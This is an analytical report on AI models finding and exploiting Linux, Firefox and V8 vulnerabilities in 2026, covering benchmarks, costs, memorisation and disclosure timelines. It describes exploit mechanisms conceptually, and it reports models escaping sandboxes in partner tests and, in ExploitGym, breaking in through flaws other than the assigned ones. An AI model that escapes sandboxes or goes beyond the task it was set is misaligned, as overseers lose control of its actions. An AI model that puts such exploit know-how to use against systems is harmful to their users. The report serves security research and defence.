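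The model was much more successful as a local user. The researchers had nearly a dozen examples of it combining two to four flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access. The epoll exploit illustrates such a chain and may be one of those examples.

A local attacker has big advantages over a remote one, who can only send messages and see what comes back. The local attacker can run programs that arrange the kernel's memory, read leaked addresses and try again after a failure. The epoll flaw came with a root exploit and the NFS flaw did not, although the NFS flaw let a remote attacker write 944 bytes of their choice and the epoll flaw involved only a single number that the attacker did not control.

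The April limit on remote exploits lasted about six months. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had exploited a use-after-free in Linux's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that the exploit could run commands as root on servers using MPTCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several network paths. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fix when the article appeared. The April result therefore no longer describes what AI can do against Linux, although the exploit applied only to servers using MPTCP.

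### More root exploits from May to November 2026

In May, Carlini reported a flaw in io_uring, an interface that lets programs hand the kernel many file and network operations at once. The kernel puts writes to the same file into a numbered queue so that they run in order. Other operations belong to no queue, but the kernel recorded their queue number as zero, which was also the number of a real queue. When a program cancelled a write, the kernel could treat an unrelated operation as the last item in queue zero and keep a pointer to that operation after freeing it.

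According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09*, the mistake affects every kernel since version 5.7. Carlini traced it to a change from August 2020. Like the futex exploit, his exploit ended by changing a cached file, and it needed no leaked address. Carlini gives a success rate of 10 to 25% per attempt but also says that the exploit typically took 10 to 150 attempts, which suggests a lower rate. Because it could try again after failing, it usually reached root within a minute or two.

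Carlini used a language model both to find the flaw and to adapt the exploit to different kernels. He got root on versions of Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Rocky and Alpine, though on Rocky he first had to turn io_uring back on. Copy Fail alarmed people partly because one script worked everywhere, whereas adapting an ordinary kernel exploit to each system takes skilled work. If a model can do that work, differences between kernels protect users less than they used to. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that defences that make an attack tedious but not impossible could become considerably weaker.

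Outside companies were also using Mythos Preview by then. In July the security firm Qualys disclosed a flaw in XFS, the file system that Red Hat Enterprise Linux uses by default. XFS can copy a file without duplicating its data by pointing both copies to the same block on the disk. When someone changes one copy, the kernel has to give it a new block.

According to Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026), the kernel checked whether a block was shared, then released a lock while it waited for space. Code that releases a lock has to re-read everything that could have changed in the meantime, but the kernel rechecked only whether the block was still shared, not whether the file still used it. If another write had moved the file to a new block, the old block belonged only to the original file, and the kernel overwrote it.

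A user could therefore overwrite the on-disk copy of a file they were only allowed to read. The flaw (CVE-2026-64600) dated from February 2017. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10 and Amazon Linux 2023 were vulnerable as installed, but Debian and Ubuntu were not, because they use a different file system by default.

Qualys had asked the model for a vulnerability similar to Dirty Cow, which was also a race in the handling of shared copies. The initial searches found nothing. The researchers then told the model to look only for races, next only in the kernel's core memory and file-system code, and finally in the individual file systems. After several rounds, it found the flaw, wrote a root exploit and drafted the advisory, and Qualys reviewed and tested the exploit. In its summary of the project, Qualys says it used the model within a manual audit and kept "strict human oversight". The researchers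 contributed less than Lee did for Copy Fail, because they told the model what kind of flaw to look for and roughly where, but not how it might work.

By April, Anthropic had scanned the kernel several thousand times with the same model. Either those scans missed the XFS flaw, or they found it and Anthropic had not yet reported it.

The finders' own accounts show how much the exploits differ in what they need:

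| Flaw | Must win a race | Needs kernel addresses | Where the finder got root | Speed or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | No | No | Four distributions, same script | Works without retries |
| Futex | No | No | Ubuntu 26 pre-release | Worked on the first attempt shown |
| Epoll | Yes | Yes | A kernel compiled for the test | About 20 seconds |
| Bad Epoll | Yes | Yes | Two kernelCTF targets | 98–99% |
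| io_uring | No | No | Five distributions, with adjustments | Usually a minute or two |
| XFS | Yes | No | Fedora Server 44 | Usually under ten seconds |

Of the six bugs, only Copy Fail had both been in the kernel for a long time and had an exploit that worked unchanged on several distributions. But the need to win a race condition offers little protection when an attacker can try thousands of times without crashing the machine, as with the XFS flaw.

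GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), one of two more AI-assisted finds made public in July, is another use-after-free in the futex code and affects kernels going back to 2011. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the find to VEGA, Nebula Security's AI platform. The reported exploit reaches root in about five seconds and succeeds 97% of the time.

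The other find, CVE-2026-53264, was in the code that schedules network traffic. As with the epoll flaw, one part of the kernel could free an entry without waiting for another part to finish reading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that Lee Jia Jie found it with AI help as an intern at the Singapore firm STAR Labs, in a first project on the Linux kernel. Calif's newcomer to browser research had a similar experience with Chrome. Both beginners worked at specialist security firms, so their cases are weak evidence about what a beginner could do alone.

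In November OpenAI announced a far larger set of findings, 948 local privilege escalation flaws in Linux that an automated pipeline had validated in a single run. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how some agents search for suspicious code and others analyse it, after which the system validates each flaw, judges whether an attacker could exploit it and writes a patch. According to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, the agents used an unreleased model to build working root exploits for all 948. For Carlini's individual reports, a person had still validated each bug and written to the maintainers.

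The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, goes too far in calling the flaws patched. OpenAI says its system generated patches, but the kernel's maintainers still have to review and accept them. For the futex flaw, the maintainers preferred a different fix. Fadilpašić also reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves roughly 630 that were not.

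The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,280 per flaw. The per-flaw figure includes the cost of searches that found nothing, but not the cost of the staff who built the pipeline or the maintainers' time.

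## Controlled tests of finding and exploiting bugs

The record of patched bugs leaves out failed searches and can't show whether a cheaper model would have found the same bugs. In a controlled test, a researcher gives one model the same task many times, or several models the same task, and counts the successes.

Researchers have to know the right answer to count successes, so most tests use bugs that someone has already found and fixed. This also lets anyone check the results and repeat the test on later models. But the model's training data may include the patch, the advisory and sometimes a full account of how to exploit the bug, and recalling the answer can look like working it out.

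New bugs avoid this problem, which is why Carlini and colleagues moved from benchmarks to zero-days. But nobody can count the new bugs a model missed, and outsiders can't check the ones it found until the embargo ends.

### How often a model finds a known flaw

Sean Heelan tested o3 on the use-after-free in the login procedure of ksmbd, the kernel's file server. He had recently found the flaw himself, which largely ruled out memorisation. He gave o3 the login code, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests, about 3,300 lines in all. An automated tool could follow his rule for choosing this code, but he set the depth at three levels because he knew that finding the flaw required it.

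Heelan ran the same query 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and he counted 28 false alarms, or about three and a half for every correct report. (The three counts add up to 102, so either one is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report.)

Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are so small that two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in five.

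When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all the server's commands, it found the login flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. This drop is harder to explain by chance. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a researcher needs 28 runs at a rate of 8 hits per 100, but about 230 at 1 per 100, and someone has to read all the reports.

Better code selection may have solved much of this problem. Intruder reproduces an August 2025 post announcing that GPT-5 could reliably find the login flaw with the help of Slice, a tool that picks out the relevant code. But Heelan had already published the flaw by then, so it was becoming a worse test for newer models.

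### Whether small models can find the same bugs

In April 2026 the security firm AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the bugs that Anthropic had used to present Mythos Preview. AISLE's bug-finding system uses models from several companies, so the firm has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test in which AISLE isolated the FreeBSD function containing the file-server overflow, gave it to eight models, and told them that its input came from the network. Each model answered a single question without tools. All eight found the overflow, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

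The models did much worse on a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that depends on numbers wrapping round when they get too large. One of the eight recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another recovered part of it. A third, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

After AISLE published these results, a reader gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested each model three times on each version. The six models that completed every run found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Three of the six reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can tell faulty code from corrected code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

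Critics also objected that AISLE's test left out the search for the vulnerable code. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* likewise stresses how much the models were told in advance. The objection is a good one because FreeBSD's kernel has roughly 35,000 files, and Mythos Preview had to find the right function among them. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what these models would do in a fully autonomous scan, but argues that any good system narrows the search before the model looks closely.

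AISLE responded with a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes notes on the file, looks for bugs, and then reviews its findings several times. It can search the rest of the code for text but cannot run anything. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that six models using this scanner found the FreeBSD overflow in 13 of 18 runs on the whole 1,653-line file. On the corrected file, they reported the old flaw in only one of 18 runs. This is a big improvement, but that count excludes any other false alarms the models may have raised about the file.

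AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel in ten hours with one of the cheapest models available. After the model reviewed its own findings, hundreds remained. The researchers examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. AISLE spent less than $100 on API use for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD.

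The scan shows that a small model can find some new kernel bugs without being told where to look, but not that small models would have matched Mythos Preview. Fort does not say whether the famous overflow would have ranked among the 30 or 40 findings that people examined, and the scanner reliably found only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier. AISLE also did not ask the small models to build working exploits, the task on which Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models.

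### Turning Firefox crashes into exploits

Anthropic's Firefox 147 test measures how well a model can exploit bugs. It began in early 2026, when Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox bugs it had found. They spent about $4,000 running the test several hundred times and got two exploits.

Anthropic then turned the exercise into a standard test, described in its system card for Mythos Preview. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, with an example of each. The researchers run five trials per category, 250 in total, each time telling the model to start from that category. To succeed fully, the model has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

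Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 (0.8%). As in the first exercise, the test left out the browser's process sandbox and its other additional defences.

The 181 successes also do not represent 181 different bugs. Almost every successful run used the same two, even when the researchers had told the model to start from a different crash. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without them. *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the charts in the system card, gives these rates of full success:

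| Model | All bugs | Without the two most-used bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% |

Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in about 85% of trials without the two bugs, but it rarely got further. Across both versions of the test, it fully exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably.

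The right number to use depends on the question. An attacker needs only one good bug, and Mythos Preview was very good at picking the best ones from a pile of crashes and exploiting them. For estimating what share of Firefox bugs the model can exploit, the relevant number is four. The 250 trials are closer to repeated tests of two bugs than to 250 separate tests.

Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the two bugs removed. Anthropic read a few of its transcripts and suspects that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected the others. If so, recognising which bugs matter can lower a model's score on this test when it lacks the skill to exploit them.

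Later models have kept improving. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on the Firefox test, and that both 5.1 models match or exceed the earlier Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* says the Fable model released in June 2026 weaponised vulnerabilities in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, but doesn't name the test. These rates equal 221 and 22 successes in 250 trials, which is consistent with the Firefox test but doesn't prove that they come from it.

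Scores from later models need more caution, because the bugs have been public since Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic has also published an account of how Opus 4.6 exploited one of them, and that account could be in the training data of any model trained since.

### Exploiting known kernel flaws

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory errors from 2024 and 2025, and the model selected 40 it considered potentially exploitable. The researchers then asked it to write a root exploit for each, using additional flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded without further human help.

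This means at least 21 successes, or 21% of the original list. The "more than half" applies only to bugs the model had chosen. Carlini and colleagues report no attempts on the other 60, so it is unclear whether the model was right to reject them.

The researchers published two of the exploits in detail. The first took half a day and cost less than $1,000. The second, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. The researchers chose these two because they thought these exploits best showed the model's abilities, so neither cost is an average. The costs also exclude failed attempts and the search for the bugs, which other people had already found.

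Earlier and outside tests suggest that exploiting kernel bugs is much harder than reproducing them. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested AI agents on 100 kernel bugs from Google's kernelCTF programme. The agents reproduced more than half, but this only required triggering the bug, not exploiting it.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an attempt to develop a working Linux kernel exploit with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent kept trying well-known methods that did not suit the way the current kernel divides up its memory. It learned this only from errors, while a human expert could rule those methods out in advance. The agent made progress once the expert pointed it to a suitable method, and the finished exploit won a kernelCTF reward. The paper concludes that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still need human expertise at critical steps. That is a fair conclusion about Opus 4.6, but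 much stronger models existed by the time the paper came out in October 2026, and one of them, Mythos Preview, had already written kernel exploits without such help.

### Larger tests, with defences on and off

Two larger benchmarks appeared in May 2026. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 fixed bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, along with the patch for each, and left the V8 sandbox on. Each model had three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn was one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A bug counted as exploited if any of the three runs succeeded.

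Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process on 18 of the 41 bugs, or 44%. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any bug under the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.7, typical of the better ones, triggered 24 bugs and gained some control inside the V8 sandbox on 12, but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 did gain full control on one bug when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool.

A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 bugs would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it exploited. Unlike the figures for Anthropic's two kernel examples, this one includes the cost of failed runs. The exploits are not complete attacks on Chrome, because the test runs V8 in a standalone program, outside the browser's process sandbox.

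The harness affected the results too. Lee and Brumley repeated the test with a harness that sent the model reminders, such as to keep working or to finish before its turns ran out. The number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the V8 sandbox rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 16 to 8, and many more runs ended early because of technical failures. The number of bugs Mythos Preview fully exploited fell from 18 to 16, but some of the 16 were bugs it had not exploited in the first test. Cheng and colleagues give its total as 21 because they combine both versions of the test.

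Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, used 898 fixed bugs, of which 185 were in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The rest were in ordinary programs. Each model received an input that triggers the bug but not the patch, and had one two-hour attempt with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The researchers then reran each model's successful cases with the defences on:

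| Model | V8, defences off | V8, defences on | Kernel, defences off | Kernel, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 38 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, but the minority that still worked would worry anyone who relies on those defences alone. The V8 defences worked much better against GPT-5.5 than against Mythos Preview.

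Mythos Preview had the highest totals on these benchmarks, but on the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many bugs and kept its lead with the defences on. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that Mythos Preview consistently outperformed all the other models, which is true of the totals but not of the kernel results.

With the V8 sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench but 17 of 185, about 9%, in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplied the patch and allowed three runs. ExploitGym included many crashes found by fuzzers, some of which may be impossible to exploit. A success rate from either benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could exploit an arbitrary V8 bug.

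The same applies to the kernel. Mythos Preview succeeded on more than half of the bugs it had selected in Anthropic's test, but on only 6% of those in ExploitGym, where it could not select the bugs and had far less time. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview was still succeeding on more bugs at the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after the first half hour.

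ExploitGym counts an attempt as a success only if the model breaks in through the bug it was given, which lowers the totals. Another AI model checks this by reading the record of the attempt. Mythos Preview broke in 226 times but used a different flaw in 69 of those cases. GPT-5.5 broke in 210 times and used a different flaw in 90. Sometimes the model found a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally it gave up on its assigned bug as hopeless and looked for another. These break-ins would be just as useful to a real attacker, but they make a controlled comparison harder.

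### How independent the tests are

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials in both benchmarks because the model was not public. For ExploitBench, it gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Software also scored every attempt without an AI judge, so the results are fairly easy to trust.

ExploitGym's results are more open to error. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper, although the academic authors designed the test. Two AI judges normally assessed each success, and people settled disagreements, but Claude was the only judge for the runs Anthropic carried out. In a check against 58 human decisions, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used the wrong bug, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high. Cheng and colleagues say that all models received identical prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues report that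 Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

Both sets of results show what the models can do for an approved researcher, which is often more than an ordinary user can get. Wang and colleagues switched off the companies' safety filters. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 never made progress towards an exploit, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks.

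Anthropic also let unnamed outside partners test an early version of Mythos Preview as they saw fit. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Anthropic does not describe the sandbox in its summary, so the result cannot be compared directly with its claims about browsers.

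### How much the models may have remembered

The clearest sign of memorisation comes from Anthropic's kernel test. In a few cases, including one for CVE-2024-1086, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs for exploiting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues disclose this in a footnote but do not say how many of the successful exploits it affected.

They argue that memory does not explain the two exploits they published, because the model had written equally sophisticated ones for new bugs. Readers could not check this in April because the exploits for new bugs were secret. The futex and epoll exploits that Anthropic has released since then support the argument, because nobody could have published a walkthrough for an unknown flaw. These exploits don't show how much public walkthroughs raised the success rate on the 40 known bugs.

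ExploitBench offers better evidence from a known bug, CVE-2023-6702. Public exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique. The model may well have remembered the bug, but it probably didn't copy this exploit. (Lee and Brumley say that all 41 bugs date from 2024 or later, which is hard to square with this one's number.)

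Another way to reduce the risk is to use bugs that became known after the model's training data ends. One ExploitGym task came from a V8 crash that Google's fuzzing system reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training cutoff. The original test case crashed a debugging version of V8 but was harmless in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still turned it into a working exploit, which it can't have remembered from a report on that bug. The exploit failed when the researchers switched the usual defences back on.

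Test designers can also make a copied answer less useful, as ExploitBench does by changing the memory layout. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 Linux and 20 Windows flaws that takes a similar approach in its Windows tasks, where the checking software chooses both the value the model has to write and the address it has to write to. This stops a model from replaying a fixed exploit, but not from reusing a published method.

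The best test bug is one that the researchers know and the public does not, as in Heelan's experiment. AISLE tried this with a 26-year-old memory error that its scanner had found in FreeBSD's networking code. Before the bug became public, six models searched the file that contained it and found it in 17 of 19 runs. The models are very unlikely to have memorised the bug, but the choice of bug favoured small models because a small model had discovered it. As is usual with a new bug, AISLE withheld the details while FreeBSD investigated, so outsiders could not repeat the runs or judge how serious the error was.

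## Disclosure timelines of three Linux kernel bugs

Kernel developers work largely in public, so a Linux flaw leaves a dated record of patches, releases and mailing-list arguments. Three flaws from the spring of 2026 have unusually full records. Theori found Copy Fail with help from its AI tool, and Claude found the epoll flaw CVE-2026-43074. Copy Fail's success prompted the search that found Dirty Frag.

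All three bugs let an ordinary user become root. One measure of the danger is the patch gap, the time between the public fix and the update. The other is how long users wait for an update once a working exploit is public.

### Copy Fail from report to publication

Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel security team on 23 March, according to Im's published timeline. The team replied the next day, developers were reviewing patches by 25 March, and the fix entered the main kernel source on 1 April. It reached users of the two newest kernel series on 11 April, in versions 6.18.22 and 6.19.12.

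Many distributions build on older "long-term" kernels, which receive fixes for years. Developers have to backport each fix, or adapt it to the older code, and nobody had done this for Copy Fail. The flaw got its CVE number on 22 April, and Theori published the flaw together with the exploit on 29 April.

That evening James (2026), a Gentoo developer, warned the oss-security list that the affected kernels before 6.18 had no fix. Three of the four distributions on which Theori had demonstrated the attack used such kernels. James had tried to backport the fix but ran into changes in the surrounding code and settled for a workaround. Theori had suggested unloading the faulty module as a workaround, but this did not work on some enterprise kernels because they have that code built in.

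Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, was preparing releases with the backported fix on the morning of 30 April. The patch gap was therefore 10 days for the newest kernels and 29 days for the older ones, plus the time each distribution needed to package the update. *Cve-2026-31431*, a thread on a Linux forum, quotes Ubuntu's security team on a stopgap update that disabled the module.

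### Who knew how serious it was

The kernel security team probably knew from the start. In a post that James quoted on the list, Theori's Brian Pak said the company had sent the team "a fully working exploit" with the report. When asked about this on 4 May, Kroah-Hartman (2026) said he did not remember, as he had seen hundreds if not thousands of reports since. Nobody in the exchange contradicted Pak.

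None of this reached the distributions. The security team's job ends when a fix enters the main source, and the team announces nothing. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the team is not allowed to warn anyone early, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. He said this was the only policy that the legal and governmental agencies had accepted.

The CVE team is a separate group of volunteers that copies its descriptions from the text accompanying a fix. The text for the Copy Fail fix described the old design as having "no benefit" and the change as removing needless complexity, but did not mention that any user could use the bug to become root.

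The CVE team gave the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 on 25 April. But Solar Designer (2026), of the Openwall project, counted 168 kernel CVEs that received scores that day, ranging from 7.1 to 9.8. A Linux distribution sorting them by score would have put Copy Fail towards the bottom. The reasoning behind the score also covered forged or leaked encrypted data but left out the main danger, the ability to change cached files. As James pointed out, a post on a public kernel list had already mentioned "page-cache exposure" on 27 March.

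Theori could have warned the distributions itself through linux-distros, their private mailing list. According to Xint Code's promotional site, Theori held the exploit back for a month "while distros prepared patches", but most distributions did not know they had patches to prepare. Pak said Theori had since learned that such details "don't automatically get forwarded downstream", so the claim may have been an honest misunderstanding.

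The site's next claim, that "the major builds are out", is harder to excuse, because Theori could have checked it by looking for an update on the systems in its own demonstration. Theori's Tim Becker told CyberScoop that AI had helped write the site and that staff had thoroughly reviewed it for accuracy. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* criticises the disclosure but repeats the error, reporting that the major distributions had issued patches before publication. By 21 May Pak and a colleague were explaining on a podcast why the exploit had come out first, and the host concluded that "mistakes were made and lessons learned" (Wilson 2026, *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*).

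### Whether a warning would have helped

Kroah-Hartman blamed the publication. He wrote that the security team gets reports of local privilege escalation all the time, and that this one stood out only after the submitter released exploit code "to show off their tool". His standing advice is to run the latest kernel release. Following it would have protected users of 6.18 and 6.19, but not users of the older series that the kernel project still maintained. Someone who had installed every 6.12 update on its release day was still vulnerable on 29 April.

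Theori's critics also have a good case, but the kernel's own instructions discourage the warning they wanted. Emily Shepherd complained on a mailing list that the wording about linux-distros was "ominous and off-putting". Kroah-Hartman replied, "Great, that's the intention!" He thinks contacting linux-distros is more trouble than it is worth.

Qualys had already stopped using linux-distros. In March it said the list had clearly been useful, because the distributions had tested the patches and prepared their updates in advance. But it said the list's rules differed so much from the kernel security team's that it would deal only with the kernel team in future. Solar Designer quoted this statement and said he could not really blame other researchers for doing the same. He still thought a well-timed warning, about a week before publication, could work in some cases.

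Copy Fail looks like one of those cases. The fix had been public since 1 April, so a private message on 22 April would have revealed little to an attacker already reading the source. The distributions did not know that this fix, out of hundreds, mattered, or that an exploit was about to appear.

Publication made the finding much easier to judge. Until 29 April, outsiders could see only an obscure change to some cryptographic code. Afterwards, anyone with a vulnerable machine could run the script and check whether it gave them root. Theori also presented the exploit as a way for defenders to test their systems and their vendors' patches, but most defenders did not yet have a patch that day.

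### Dirty Frag

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found two flaws of the same kind as Copy Fail. One was in the kernel's code for ESP, which encrypts network traffic, and the other was in RxRPC, a network protocol used mainly by one distributed file system. Both let a user change the cached copy of a file they had permission only to read. Kim (2026), in *dirtyfrag*, explains that each flaw could be exploited on systems where the other could not. The ESP flaw needs a user namespace, which Ubuntu sometimes blocks. The RxRPC flaw does not, but it needs the RxRPC module, which Ubuntu loads by default and most other distributions leave out. Disabling the module behind Copy Fail did not protect against either flaw.

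Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, in *Dirty Frag*, reconstruct the disclosure from Kim's write-up and the mailing-list archives:

- **29 April:** Kim reports the RxRPC flaw to the kernel security team and posts a patch to netdev, the public list for networking code.
- **30 April:** Kim does the same for the ESP flaw. Nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports it too.
- **4 May:** Chen posts the version of the ESP fix that developers eventually adopt.
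- **7 May:** The ESP fix enters the networking developers' source tree. Kim tells linux-distros, someone else publishes an exploit, and Kim publishes everything.

The embargo was meant to last five days, until 12 May. Kim had agreed with the distributions that the full account would be published immediately if a third party released an exploit. This was sensible because it gave defenders an accurate description instead of leaving them to work from the exploit code.

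Kim had also followed the kernel's rules, under which a reporter waits for a fix before telling linux-distros, so the patches were on a public list for a week before the distributions got their private warning.

### How the third party found the flaw

Kim said only that "an unrelated third party" had published the exploit. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that nobody knew who it was. The phrase "broken embargo" suggests a leak by someone on the private list, but the person who came forward gave a different explanation.

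SiCk (2026) wrote to oss-security on the evening of 7 May in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*. Brad Spengler, a well-known kernel security developer, had publicly said that the ESP fix belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, saw what an attacker could do without it, and built an exploit. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know about the 12 May date, and apologised to Kim.

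James thanked SiCk for correcting the record and said the episode showed how quickly people were turning fixes into exploits. SiCk told iTnews that no AI was involved in the discovery (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). "Anyone can read code commits," SiCk said, adding that nobody can break an embargo they never agreed to.

This account is plausible because the fix was public and SiCk's exploit attacks the flaw it repairs. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat put more weight on the mailing list, where the patches had named the vulnerable functions a week earlier. Either source could explain the exploit without a leak. But SiCk described the exploit as "at least one" of those in circulation, so another could have had a different origin.

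The failed embargo gave outsiders better evidence than a successful one would have. Chen had found the ESP flaw independently, and SiCk had built an exploit without seeing Kim's, so three people had reached the same flaw in different ways before most distributions had shipped a fix.

On 8 May Kroah-Hartman announced that the newest stable kernels fixed the ESP flaw but that no released kernel fixed the RxRPC one. The RxRPC fix dates from 10 May, three days after the exploit. The Record reported that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches or mitigations by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still working on theirs.

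The ESP fix also accidentally opened the way to another root flaw, Fragnesia, which Kim estimated was exploitable for about nine days. Schaumann noticed that Fragnesia's finders gave conflicting accounts of which kernels it affected. Kim (2026), in *Linux kernel*, reported on 21 May that developers had merged a fix for the remaining public variants except Fragnesia, which had a separate patch.

### Why a fix can reveal a flaw

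A source commit records a change to a program's code, including which lines the developers removed or added. If a commit adds a length check, the program presumably did not check that length before. A reader who knows the code can then work out what input would have caused harm.

The ESP fix made the kernel recognise when network data was in memory that something else was using, and copy the data before changing it. This clearly implied that the kernel had been changing shared memory directly. A week earlier, that might have looked like a minor correctness problem. After Copy Fail, people like Spengler knew that the shared memory could be a cached system file and changing it could give an attacker root.

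Developers can hide some of this by writing a vague description. They did so for Copy Fail, intentionally or not, and there is no report of anyone attacking it before Theori published. But a vague description does little to stop an expert who reads the code, and it misleads the people at distributions who have to pick the urgent fixes out of a long list. Dirty Frag's patches described the fault clearly because reviewers needed that, but attackers could read the description too.

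### The epoll flaw

Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini reported CVE-2026-43074 on 29 March with a working root exploit. The fix entered the main kernel source four days later, on 2 April. Anthropic says the patch was released on 11 April, but that date is probably too early for users of stable kernels. The stable versions released that day were 6.18.22 and 6.19.12, while OSV's *CVE-2026-43074* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists the fix from 6.18.24 and 6.19.14.

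The CVE followed on 6 May. Its description, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2026-43074 Detail* (2026), says that "in certain situations" the kernel frees some memory while another thread is using it. It does not mention root access or that the maintainers had received a working exploit more than five weeks earlier.

Red Hat opened a medium-severity ticket for the flaw the same day. It released fixes for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 on 8 July, 97 days after the fix entered the mainline kernel (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-43074 kernel*, 2026). Some versions with extended support did not get fixes until 14 July.

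Debian's trixie release got the fix much sooner. Debian's *CVE-2026-43074* lists it in kernel 6.12.85-1, which Debian shipped on 30 April to deal with Copy Fail. Because Debian took the whole kernel release, it also got the epoll fix, six days before the flaw's CVE was published. This is a good argument for Kroah-Hartman's advice, because updating to a complete release brings in fixes whose importance nobody has recognised yet, provided that the developers have backported them.

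Other people's exploits became public before Anthropic released its report. An independent researcher had submitted one to Google's kernelCTF programme by 8 July, according to Jaeyoung Chung's account, which Schaumann posted that day. On 4 August Akiyoshi Kurita told Red Hat about another, which gave root access on a Pixel 10 Pro and reportedly worked more than 80% of the time. It targeted one Android kernel, but the flaw is in code that all Linux systems share, so Kurita asked Red Hat to reassess the severity. The ticket still listed the severity as medium after its last change in late October.

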